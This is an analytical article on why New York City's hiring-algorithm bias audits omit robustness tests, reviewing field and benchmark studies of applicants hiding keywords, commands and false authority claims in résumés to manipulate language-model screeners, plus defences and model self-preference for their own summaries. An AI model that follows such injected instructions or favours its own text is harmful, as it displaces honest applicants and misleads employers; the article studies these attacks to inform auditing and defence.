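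Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early public audits of hiring algorithms and argues that auditing alone will not produce accountability. It calls for more specific standards for what counts as an audit, and for regulators to enforce them. *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), by the auditor BABL AI, notes that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. It describes the auditor's job as giving an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing, so the company itself may do some of the testing behind a published audit.

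Companies may also test for manipulation privately. An accredited body audited Pymetrics' security twice a year, and the public would hardly have known if the company's bias auditors had not mentioned it in their paper. Those audits concerned information security, so they probably did not cover applicants who cheated at the company's assessment games. Other vendors could be testing for manipulation, but they have no reason to describe those tests in a document about bias. They might also have a good reason to keep the results private, because a report listing which kinds of hidden text worked would help applicants cheat.

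At least one vendor, hireEZ, has worked with Zhang and colleagues on detecting hidden text, but not as part of a bias audit. The work is public because the researchers published a paper on it. An applicant who read only posted bias audits would not learn of it.

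## Explanations for the focus on fairness

Nobody seems to have decided to exclude robustness to manipulation from New York City's bias audits. The people who wrote the law, lobbied over it and now carry it out argued about which tools it should cover, who may audit them and how to measure bias. The records of those arguments contain no reason for the missing robustness tests, so the explanations below all rest partly on inference.

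### Interviews and public comments

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* between July and December 2023, just after enforcement began. They sent 42 invitations to firms that had published audits and to people earlier interviewees had recommended. Not all of these firms agreed to take part, and the big management consultancies had not yet entered this market.

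The researchers also read the 46 public comments that DCWP received in January 2023 on the last draft of its rules. These included 13 from civil society organisations (some of the researchers had signed comments themselves), seven from developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from employment platforms. Labour unions hardly took part.

Vendors asked for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audit. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups wanted DCWP to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. DCWP kept the condition, as industry wanted. One interviewee in Groves's *Code & conduct* (2024), a companion report for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, blames the narrow scope on a "quite heavy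 lobby" by the larger employment companies.

Lobbying helps explain why so few employers have posted audits, but it poorly explains what the audits measure, because neither account mentions anyone proposing tests for manipulation or lobbying against them.

Neither security testing nor applicants tricking hiring tools comes up in the interview findings or the summary of the comments. This is fairly weak evidence, because the interviewers asked about the auditors' organisations, client relations, methods and advice for policymakers, so an auditor who had thought about hidden text might have had no reason to mention it. But several interviewees described services well beyond the legal minimum, including data governance, ethics training and legal advice. If any of them had regularly tested tools for manipulation, they would probably have mentioned it. The gaming that interviewees did discuss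 was by companies. One auditor pointed out that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose the rows of a client's data that gave the best results.

### A number from the 1970s

Discrimination law gave auditors a ready-made calculation, the four-fifths rule. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. Watkins and Chen could not find an official reason for choosing 80%. According to one account, some of the guidance's drafters wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on the midpoint. The drafters also wanted a test of statistical significance, but the state's enforcement staff could not have run one in every case.

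A federal office that oversaw government contractors used the figure in a 1974 memo as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Four agencies adopted it in 1978, when the EEOC's chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, had as many as 80,000 investigations a year to sort through. In their introduction to the Guidelines, the EEOC and the other agencies called the rule a "practical device" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies. Some employers and professionals preferred significance tests, but the agencies replied that most employers could not rely on them because they hire too few people for most jobs.

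Software has since made the calculation even easier. Watkins and Chen looked at seven fairness toolkits, software packages that compute bias measures for developers, and found that six suggest the 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, passes a model if a group's figure is between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. It applies the same range to false positive rates, which the 1978 rule doesn't cover. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn doesn't suggest a threshold. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who had looked for one in Fairlearn and, finding none, used the 80% from IBM's toolkit.

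Regulators designed the four-fifths rule to judge decisions that employers had already made. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule* that developers now also use tests like it as targets when building models, which raises new worries about gaming.

The December 2022 draft rules from New York City's DCWP describe the required calculations as consistent with the section of the Guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule.

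However, the city left out the 80% threshold and had to invent a measure for tools that produce scores. DCWP's first draft, from September 2022, compared the groups' average scores, but the agency switched to the median after objections. *Bias audit laws* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of these options on real recruitment data. Comparing scores with the average showed no group below four-fifths. The median showed a low rate for Black candidates, and the recruiting company's own cut-off also showed one for candidates of two or more ethnicities. The four researchers work at Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but this result does not make the audits look especially good.

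The inherited calculation explains why the city started with impact ratios better than why it added no other tests. The agency was able to replace one new fairness measure with another in three months, so it could presumably also have written a simple test for hidden text. EU legislators had no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and they wrote duties on both bias and attacks. This offers some support for the idea that the inherited calculation mattered, but the EU AI Act also covers far more than hiring, which could explain the difference equally well.

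Withdrawing the federal four-fifths threshold may not change much, because the city's formulas would remain, as would the toolkits, which people have downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action to rescind them in November, effective January 2027.

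### Audits that stop before validity

In a federal case, an employer usually has to prove that a test is valid only after someone shows that it disadvantages a group. The agencies knew in 1978 that this might protect bad tests, because psychologists had told them that the draft encouraged employers to use invalid procedures as long as these had no adverse impact. The agencies added that any procedure "should be as job-related as possible", but still let employers choose between proving validity and eliminating the adverse impact.

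New York City's audit covers only the first part of this process, measuring disparity. An easily tricked tool would be more likely to fail the second part, showing validity, so auditors may skip robustness because they never get that far. But the order of proof cannot be the whole reason, because the city's audit stops even when it finds a large disparity, whereas a federal investigator would normally then ask for evidence of validity.

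Hilliard and colleagues compare several state bills that followed the city's law. Most would require the same kind of outcome audit, but S7623, which a New York State legislator introduced in August 2023, would require more. Auditors would have to report whether the traits and techniques a tool uses are scientifically valid ways to evaluate performance. They would also examine the training data, look for inputs that stand in for race or sex, and consider applicants with disabilities. As Hilliard and colleagues describe them, these requirements do not mention manipulation, so an audit that covers validity may still not test whether the tool can be tricked.

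### Records that employers already hold

Fairness audits may have looked cheap because employers already had the data. The Guidelines had long called for employers to keep records for each group, so legislators could naturally have assumed that an auditor would be able to calculate the results from these by simple division. The available records do not show legislators making this argument, but DCWP's rules favor historical data, which suggests that the agency expected the data to exist.

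In practice, auditors had trouble getting the data. Vendors often held it and did not want to release it, and non-disclosure agreements made access harder. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Some clients had never collected data on ethnicity or gender because they considered it too sensitive, and then claimed that their tools could not be biased. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some auditors guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names, which the rules prohibit. The federal EEO-1 report is not much help because it counts an employer's workers, whereas a selection rate requires a count of applicants. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed to stop requiring the report.

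An auditor can test for manipulation without these records by using made-up résumés, but needs permission to submit them. A vendor that won't share a spreadsheet might refuse this too, and Groves and colleagues warn that anti-hacking laws can expose auditors to legal liability if they collect data from a system without authorisation. An employer could avoid part of the problem by submitting the résumés through its own account, if its contract with the vendor allows that.

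The convenience of the data is a plausible explanation for what legislators expected, but a weak one for why auditors kept to fairness after they found out how hard the data were to get.

### Different professions and agencies

Civil rights advocates pushed for the law, and its sponsor, Councilwoman Laurie Cumbo, wanted to curb unjust hiring practices and promote equality. The council put an agency that protects consumers and workers in charge of the rules. When Groves and colleagues asked auditors what qualified them, the auditors named fields including social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Hilliard and colleagues want psychologists, lawyers, computer scientists and policymakers to design better bias audits together, but do not mention security specialists.

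The records show who took part, but not whether security specialists would have asked for different tests. It seems likely that they would have, since a civil rights lawyer reviewing a hiring tool will probably ask whom it excludes, while a security engineer will ask how to get past it.

Still, the two groups are not completely separate. The computer scientists who audited pymetrics in 2020 tried to get a biased model past its fairness check, so fairness auditors can evidently think like attackers. Some of the interviewees were already preparing clients for the EU AI Act, which requires hiring tools to resist manipulation. An audit firm with software engineers could learn in a day how to doctor a PDF, although testing a tool thoroughly would take more skill. The division between professions probably did more to keep anyone from suggesting a robustness test than to keep auditors from carrying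 one out.

### No pass mark, and bad timing

Robustness has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. A regulator limiting successful attacks to 5% or 20% would have to defend the choice without precedent. But the city's law has no pass mark for fairness either, and laboratories test face and fingerprint readers against fakes under a standard that doesn't set one. The history of the 80% figure also suggests that a regulator can adopt a pass mark with little scientific basis.

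A more serious difficulty is that the results of robustness tests are hard to compare. Two auditors with the same records should calculate the same impact ratio. But if they test a résumé screener's robustness, one might report that 2% of attacks succeeded and the other 40%, because the second knew more effective attacks. A legislator who wants applicants to be able to compare employers therefore has a good reason to prefer the impact ratio. A regulator could reduce the problem by prescribing a set of attacks, but applicants would keep inventing new ones.

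The law and the first draft of its rules also predate ChatGPT. The city council began considering the law in 2020 and passed it in December 2021. DCWP published its first draft rules on 23 September 2022 and held a hearing on 4 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. DCWP published its second draft on 23 December and held the final hearing a month later. The council could hardly have foreseen that applicants would hide commands to a chatbot in their résumés, and DCWP had little time to notice the problem.

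This explains the missing references to prompt injection quite well, but not why nobody mentioned keyword stuffing, which worked on much older software. The arrival of chatbots also did not prompt an immediate change. S7623 came almost nine months after ChatGPT, and DCWP has left its rules unchanged.

### What psychologists knew about faking

Designers of employment tests have known for decades that applicants adjust their answers. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire from the early 1940s that police forces and other employers later used, includes a scale for spotting people who deny even trivial faults. Other test designers tried forced-choice questions, which make applicants pick between statements that sound equally flattering. Researchers have also asked volunteers to fake personality tests and found that they can generally raise their scores.

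Psychologists still disagree about how much faking matters. Some argue that personality scores predict job performance reasonably well even if some applicants fake, while others worry that fakers end up at the top of the ranking. Both can be true. If five of 100 applicants fake their way into the ten who get interviews, the scores may still predict performance fairly well overall, but fakers will have taken half of the interviews.

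The people who made and applied the audit rules had access to this knowledge. The American Psychological Association was among more than 200 organisations and individuals that commented on the draft Guidelines in 1978. The agencies' published analysis of those comments discusses validity in great detail but does not mention faking. At least one of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had a background in occupational psychology.

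Hilliard and colleagues explain that industrial psychologists help build hiring tools and often test them on a panel of participants before release. These participants, like current staff in a validity study, have little reason to fake. Hilliard and colleagues discuss video interviews, assessment games and personality scores at some length, but they do not discuss faking.

Ignorance therefore doesn't convincingly explain the gap, at least among psychologists. They may have seen faking as part of validity, and so as a problem for the test's designer to handle in a step that the city's audit leaves out. None of the records confirms this, but it would explain why nobody wrote faking into an audit even though the profession knew so much about it.

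### Whether employers need a mandate

Perhaps legislators were right not to require robustness audits. Shopkeepers check for forged banknotes without an audit law because they bear the loss, and an employer whose screening tool advances the wrong people bears a loss too. But an employer may never notice bias, because it can reject good applicants from one group and still fill every vacancy with good applicants from another. On this view, the law should require fairness audits and let employers buy whatever protection against manipulation they want.

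Some of the evidence supports this objection. For example, no US hiring rule required hireEZ to add its detectors for hidden text.

One reply is that the employers who want the protection usually don't control the tool. Groves and colleagues point out that employers typically do not build their hiring software and may not have access to the parts a thorough audit would examine. Employers who see only a ranked list cannot easily tell which candidates used hidden text, so they may not know to switch to a better product, and the vendor loses sales only if its customers discover the problem.

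This reply is only partly right. An employer can put white text in a résumé, apply for its own vacancy and look at the score, which is much easier than measuring bias. A large employer can also demand test results before it signs a contract. Small employers have less bargaining power, and even large ones would struggle to test every trick. A mandate would make more sense for vendors, because one fix would protect all of a vendor's customers. New Jersey's bill S1588 would require vendors to provide bias audits, and Groves and colleagues suggest that future audit laws do something similar.

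The better reply is that hiding text harms honest applicants. Suppose an employer interviews ten people for one job, and one of them took an honest applicant's place by hiding text. The interviewer notices that this person lacks the skills and hires the best of the other nine. If honest candidates' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of ten will average about 91 and the best of nine will average 90. The employer loses about one point of quality and an hour of someone's time, while the displaced applicant loses a one-in-ten chance of the job and will probably never know why.

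An employer deciding how much to spend on a robust tool will consider its own losses but has little reason to consider those of applicants. The auditor may not consider applicants' losses either. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that candidates and companies have very different needs, and that the auditor was not responsible for satisfying both at once. Employers will therefore tend to buy less protection than honest applicants would want.

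That does not show that the shortfall is large, or that a compulsory audit is the best way to fix it. If five of the ten interviewees had cheated, the employer would be choosing from five honest candidates, the best of whom would score about 83 on average. It would also have wasted half its interviews, so it would have a much stronger reason to buy a better tool. If the interviewer couldn't spot the cheats, the employer might hire one, which would give it an even stronger reason. The argument for a mandate is strongest when enough people cheat to displace many honest applicants, but interviewers catch them easily enough that employers don't much mind. Whether hiring fits this description depends on how many applicants try to trick these tools and how often they succeed.

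## Manipulation of résumé screening tools, in the field and in experiments

Hidden text is rare in real résumés. Zhang and colleagues found it in about 1% of those they examined. In experiments, its effect ranges from almost nothing to success nearly every time, depending on the model, the kind of text and what the other applicants do. The experiments all ran language models directly rather than testing a commercial screening product, so they give only a rough idea of how often applicants succeed with real employers.

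### How many applicants hide text

The vendor hireEZ supplied two sets of résumés. One has 83,277 résumés from its applicant-matching product, covering July 2024 to November 2025. The other has 113,405 from employers' applicant tracking systems, which store applications, and goes back to July 2019. The researchers' main detector flagged 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second, a total of 2,030 résumés.

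Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but their figures show a rise followed by a fall. In the longer series, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The newer set shows a similar decline, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The number of résumés with hidden text still grew in that set because applications grew faster than the rate fell. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but did not test either idea.

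The figures for 2019 to 2023 also show that applicants hid text before employers commonly screened with language models. They mostly hid skills, experience and phrases from job advertisements, presumably to get past keyword filters. Hidden qualifications made up 95.7% of the cases in the older set and 90.5% in the newer one, and the rest were commands to the model. The researchers found no computer-optimised gibberish, a kind of attack that academics study a lot.

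The study also compared groups of applicants, but not by sex or race, so it can't show whether hidden text shifts an impact ratio. The differences it found are small. In the newer set, the rate of hidden text was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with only a bachelor's. It was 1.29% in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. The rate for people with a PhD was only 0.56%, but that figure comes from seven résumés. Technology workers' rate was close to the average, and they accounted for the most cases because there were so many of them.

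One of the researchers works at hireEZ, which uses the study's detectors in its product and so benefits if the problem looks common. But 1% is not a very alarming number, and the researchers published their detection code. Outsiders can run it on other résumés but can't check the original count, because the résumés are confidential.

The study can show how often people try to manipulate a tool but not how often they succeed, because the résumés had no record of which applicants advanced and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems, to avoid harming real applicants.

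### Whether the count missed many cases

Zhang and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound, partly because they think their detectors rarely miss anything. To check this, they ran two detectors on 62,029 résumés from the newer set, then reviewed samples by hand.

| Result of the two detectors | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
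| Only the main detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but the sample was too small to rule out a rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 100 clean résumés would still be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, called the rule of three. If you check n cases and find none of what you are looking for, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Suppose that a share p of the unflagged résumés contains hidden text. The chance that 100 random ones are all clean is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, and the upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

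(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ 3.

The check is therefore compatible with hidden text in nearly 3% of the unflagged résumés, about three times the measured prevalence. In the worst case, the detectors missed hidden text in about 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés. The samples suggest that they correctly identified about 724, so the true share with hidden text could be as high as 4%. That is an upper limit, and the real number of misses may well be tiny. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, the researchers would have had to check about 3,000 and find none.

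The figure might also be too high, because the main detector raises false alarms. It flagged 793 of the 62,029 résumés, and judging from the samples, about 683 of those were real. Adding the 41 cases that only the second detector caught gives 724, which is 69 fewer than the number flagged. The flagged share is therefore a lower bound only if both detectors missed at least 69 more cases, or about 0.11% of the unflagged résumés, and the check of 100 can't show whether they did. "About 1%" is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but the evidence doesn't establish "at least 1%".

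### How often manipulation changes a model's rating

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of different kinds of hidden text, in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They had nine models rate 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings as "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". They then added manipulative text to the profiles and asked for new ratings. The text was of four kinds: commands to the model, hidden keywords, invented experience and false statements about what the job required. The table gives success rates for some of the models. "Reasoning" refers to how much intermediate work a model does before it answers, which the user can adjust.

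| Model | Commands | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | False job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 83% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

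The paper's headline success rate of over 80% holds only for some combinations of text and model setting. False job requirements succeeded more than 80% of the time on four of the twelve model settings. The other three kinds of text did so only on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning. Hidden keywords, the closest match to what Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés, were the least effective kind on most of the models, succeeding 7% to 23% of the time.

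Hidden keywords raised 9% of GPT-5 mini's ratings at the high reasoning setting and 94% at the minimal setting. A vendor that lowered the setting to save money could make hidden keywords about ten times as likely to work, without changing the model. Its customers probably wouldn't notice, and a robustness test run before the change would no longer be good evidence of the tool's robustness.

These rates need some care because Mu and colleagues count any rise from the model's own earlier rating as a success. A move from "potential match" to "strong match" counts as much as one from "not a match" to "potential match", even if the employer would have interviewed the candidate either way. The formula also doesn't subtract rises that would have happened by chance if someone had submitted the same profile twice.

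Candidates who already have the top rating can't rise, but they also count in the denominator of the success rate, which makes models that give many top ratings look more robust than they are. In a larger comparison of 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model rated 34% of candidates as strong matches before any manipulation, so its success rate could hardly have exceeded 66%. False job requirements succeeded 53% of the time on that model, which would be about 80% of the candidates who had room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only 1% as strong matches, so its 51% success rate is close to the rate among candidates who could rise.

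Together, the benchmark and the field study give a very rough idea of the scale. If ten of 1,000 job applicants hide keywords, a success rate of 7% to 23% means that one or two of them get a better rating. If the employer interviews 20 people, one or two undeserved places is a noticeable share, but not a disaster. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the number would be eight, which is much more serious.

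Mu and colleagues also tested whether manipulation helps clearly unsuitable candidates. Three people with hiring experience judged 61 pairs, and all three agreed that 19 of the candidates were not a match. In this small sample, the models rejected 95% of the candidates without manipulation, but rated 42% of them as potential or strong matches with it.

The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and the models did no better. In the comparison of 463 pairs, the DeepSeek model rated 80% of candidates as potential or strong matches, while Gemini rated 20% that way. The employer's choice of model may affect an honest applicant more than anything other applicants hide in their files.

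### Results on newer models and real résumés

Most of these models are now old. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones as well, using prompt injection in long documents, including résumés. All of its attacks are instructions to make a particular decision, so they resemble the less common kind of hidden text in the field study.

Without any injected text, the models accepted 5% of the unqualified candidates. Simple commands raised the acceptance rate for the same candidates to 11–18% on GPT-4o and 18–29% on GPT-4.1. Text that claimed to come from someone in authority raised it to 76% on GPT-4o and 98% on GPT-4.1.

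The authority attack succeeded against GPT-5.6, the newest OpenAI model in the study, 61% of the time on average across résumés, academic papers, emails and computer code. The averages for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were about 79% and 83%, which suggests some progress but not a solution. Liu and colleagues give no separate résumé figure for GPT-5.6, so the attack could succeed more or less often on résumés than the average.

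The authority attack's success also depended on the type of résumé. Against the small Llama model that the researchers used for most of their tests, it worked every time on made-up résumés but only 42% of the time on real ones from a job site. The researchers say their results on real documents closely match those on made-up ones, which is broadly true of the papers they tested but not of the résumés. A vendor or auditor who tests only with made-up résumés could therefore greatly overstate how vulnerable a tool is. A tester who tries only simple commands could make the opposite mistake and conclude that GPT-4.1 is fairly safe.

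Neither team put its documents through a complete hiring product. A commercial tool might remove hidden text before passing a résumé to the model, or extract only certain fields, which could make an attack fail. It might also rely on an old keyword filter that is easier to manipulate than any of these models. The benchmarks are good evidence that models differ and that a vendor can't assume its model is safe, but they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a particular product.

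### What defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tried two defences. One adds a line to the model's instructions telling it to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other trains the model further, on general examples, to recognise instructions that don't belong in a document. The added line cut the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points, the training by 15.4 and the two together by 26.3.

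Both defences also made the model reject more people who hadn't manipulated anything. It accepted 46.2% of these candidates without a defence, 33.7% with the instruction, 35.9% with the training and 26.8% with both. The combined defence therefore rejected about four in ten of the honest candidates whom the model would otherwise have accepted.

The combined defence does more harm than good when few applicants cheat. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them hide keywords. The defence lowers the success rate of hidden keywords from 16.3% to 6.6%, so it stops about ten of them. It also rejects about 1,900 additional honest applicants. Not all of those rejections are necessarily mistakes, because Mu and colleagues compare the model with its own earlier decisions rather than with applicants' actual qualifications. But even if only a tenth were mistakes, the defence would wrongly reject about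 190 people to stop about ten.

Defences can also make a model more vulnerable. Liu and colleagues tested a version of the small Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. On real résumés, the authority attack succeeded 100% of the time against this version, compared with 42% against the ordinary model. The same defence had stopped nearly every attack in earlier tests on short texts.

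Most general-purpose detectors that could flag suspicious résumés for a recruiter also did badly. Of the nine that Liu and colleagues ran on synthetic résumés, three flagged nearly all the clean ones and two missed every attack. Meta's Prompt Guard did better, catching 58% of attacks with no false alarms on 100 clean résumés. By the rule of three, though, its false alarm rate could still be 3%. If 1% of applicants cheated, that rate would mean about five false alarms for every attack caught.

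Prompt Guard did far worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it on 10,000 real résumés, finding five of the 100 confirmed to contain hidden text. General detectors look for commands, and a hidden list of genuine-sounding skills looks like any other part of a résumé. The researchers' own detectors do better because they compare what the software extracts with what a person can see. Their main detector costs about $20 to run on the full set of nearly 200,000 résumés. Part of its advantage over Prompt Guard in this test, however, comes from how the 100 cases were chosen, since both of the researchers' detectors had already caught all of them.

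### When many applicants do it

An applicant's gain also depends on the competition. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten synthetic candidates for an IT support job. Some résumés contained a line of praise or a command to rank the candidate first, neither of which added a qualification.

When all ten candidates had the same experience and only one manipulated, praise moved that candidate up in 86% of trials on DeepSeek-V3.2, by an average of 4.2 places. Praise worked only 7% of the time on GPT-4o mini. The command worked 85% of the time on DeepSeek and 60% on GPT-4o mini.

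The advantage shrank as more candidates joined in, and on DeepSeek it had almost disappeared once about 80% of them were manipulating. Much of this is simple arithmetic. Ten equal candidates finish in place 5.5 on average. If k of them manipulate and take the top k places, their average place is (k + 1)/2, so the average gain is:

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

One manipulator can gain at most 4.5 places on average, close to what Baxi and colleagues measured on DeepSeek. Eight manipulators can gain only one place each. The smaller gains with more manipulators therefore don't show that the model has become harder to manipulate.

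Honest applicants are also worse off. In the same example, each one drops by k/2 places, which is half a place when one person cheats and four places when eight do. As more people cheat, manipulation stops being a useful way to get ahead, but honest applicants fall further behind, so they might cheat just to keep their place. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on other candidates, so this is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

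In the field study, by contrast, few applicants hid text in their résumés. If 1% of applicants do so, a pool of ten will usually have no manipulators and a pool of 200 will have about two, so an applicant who hides text will compete against few or no others who do the same.

The arithmetic also applies only to rankings. A tool that advances everyone above a fixed score doesn't limit how many applicants advance, so every manipulator could gain at once. The employer would then notice a longer shortlist and would probably raise the cut-off, which would hurt honest applicants.

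Baxi and colleagues also tested pools in which half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. They conclude that manipulation is less effective on average when candidates differ, and that weaker candidates can occasionally overtake stronger ones. This fits most of their results, but "occasionally" understates the effect of the command on DeepSeek, which moved less experienced candidates up 93% of the time, by an average of 6.5 places. If the more experienced candidates normally fill the top five places, the others average eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places takes them almost to the top.

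The experiment covers one job, two models and résumés that differ mainly in years of experience. It shows how competition changes the value of a trick, which an auditor who tests one doctored résumé at a time will miss. The effect sizes probably don't carry over to other jobs, especially as real applicants mostly add hidden qualifications rather than hidden praise.

### Résumés written by language models

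Applicants can also gain an advantage without hiding anything. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer résumé summaries they wrote themselves. The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Several models each wrote a new summary of every candidate from the rest of the résumé, then chose between their own version and the original.

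The larger models had a "self-preference bias" of 67% to 82% after the researchers adjusted for differences in the writing, such as length, tone and word choice. This bias is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human one. GPT-4o's bias of 82% therefore means that it picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs of human and model summaries without knowing who had written which. The models tended to choose their own summaries even where the reviewers preferred the human one, which suggests that better writing doesn't fully explain the models' choices. Preferences between different models were weaker and less consistent. GPT-4o, for instance, preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so "self-preference" may partly be a preference for the way language models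 write in general.

In a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations, candidates whose résumé summary was written by the model screening them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates with human-written summaries. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Each simulated pool contained two versions of the same five people, so the versions differed in little except style. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, which would probably reduce the effect. The main experiment was also narrow, because the models saw only the two summaries and no job description.

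Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered its bias from 82% to 61%. Letting it vote alongside two much smaller models lowered the bias to 30%. This second result may overstate the improvement, because the small models hold two of the three votes and even a panel that chose at random would have no bias. Xu and colleagues did not report whether the panel still chose the better candidates.

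Asking a chatbot to polish a résumé summary is not cheating, but it changes the score for a reason unrelated to the job. Because the polished summary contains no hidden text, a tool could resist every kind of hidden text and still favor applicants who use a particular chatbot. Xu and colleagues suggest that outside auditors should measure this bias alongside the usual comparisons between demographic groups.

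### Testing validity and fairness together

To tell whether a tool has been fooled, a tester needs to know the right answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) build pairs of résumés for which the right answer is known. They generate a résumé that meets a job description's requirements, then add or remove one, two or three relevant qualifications. A valid tool should prefer the version with more qualifications. They also make pairs with the same qualifications but different signs of race and gender, such as names or awards, and a valid tool should decline to choose between these.

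The test covered nine models. They picked the better candidate 44% to 93% of the time when the candidates differed by one qualification, and 73% to 99% of the time when they differed by three. Random choice would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with GPT-5 close behind. Most errors were refusals to choose, which a recruiter could catch, but one small Llama model usually erred by picking the weaker candidate.

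The models did worse when the candidates were equally qualified. With demographic information present, most of them picked a winner in more than 10% of the equal pairs. When the researchers forced a choice every time, White men had the lowest selection rates overall, although the pattern varied by job. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed clear differences despite scoring better on validity. An auditor who measured only validity or only group differences would have ranked these two models in the wrong order on the other property.

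Language models generated the résumés in the main test, so self-preference could have distorted the results. It probably didn't, because the same model generated both résumés in a pair, and the screening models did not consistently do better on résumés they had generated themselves. But when Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same, so the method seems better for comparing tools than for predicting how well one will work in practice.

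Castleman and colleagues present their method as a way for auditors to measure the validity and fairness that laws such as New York City's require, although the city's law requires only a fairness check. An auditor can use the same made-up résumés to test both validity and fairness, without any of the employer's records.

A model does well on the direct-comparison test by selecting the candidate whose résumé lists one extra qualification. The test does not cover manipulation, and a good result could even be a warning sign, because the model can't tell a hidden, false qualification from a real one unless another part of the tool compares the file with the visible page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the candidate with one more qualification about nine times out of ten, so in a close contest it might well choose a candidate who had invented one. Hidden keywords succeeded much less often in most of the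 tests by Mu and colleagues, but there the added text had to move a candidate into a higher category, whereas any small difference can decide a direct comparison. The direct comparison is closer to what happens when hundreds of similar people apply for one job.

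## What theory says about fairness figures when people adapt

Most of these experiments change the résumé but not the screening tool. In practice, an employer can respond to manipulation, for example by raising the score an applicant needs, and applicants can then respond to the higher cutoff. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, which treats screening as a game between the person who sets a rule and the people it assesses. Their results show how an impact ratio can change when applicants adapt, and why protecting a tool against manipulation can disadvantage one group.

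### Strategic classification as a game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students do better at school when their parents own many books. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, but parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads.

In their game, the rule-setter moves first and publishes a rule. Each applicant then decides whether to change what they submit, and the rule-setter anticipates this when choosing the rule. The applicant submits:

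Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)]

Here x is the applicant's real features, such as skills and experience, and y is any set of features they could present instead. The decision f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of turning x into y. "Argmax" means the y that maximizes the expression in brackets. An applicant the rule already accepts changes nothing. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected applicant changes their features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2.

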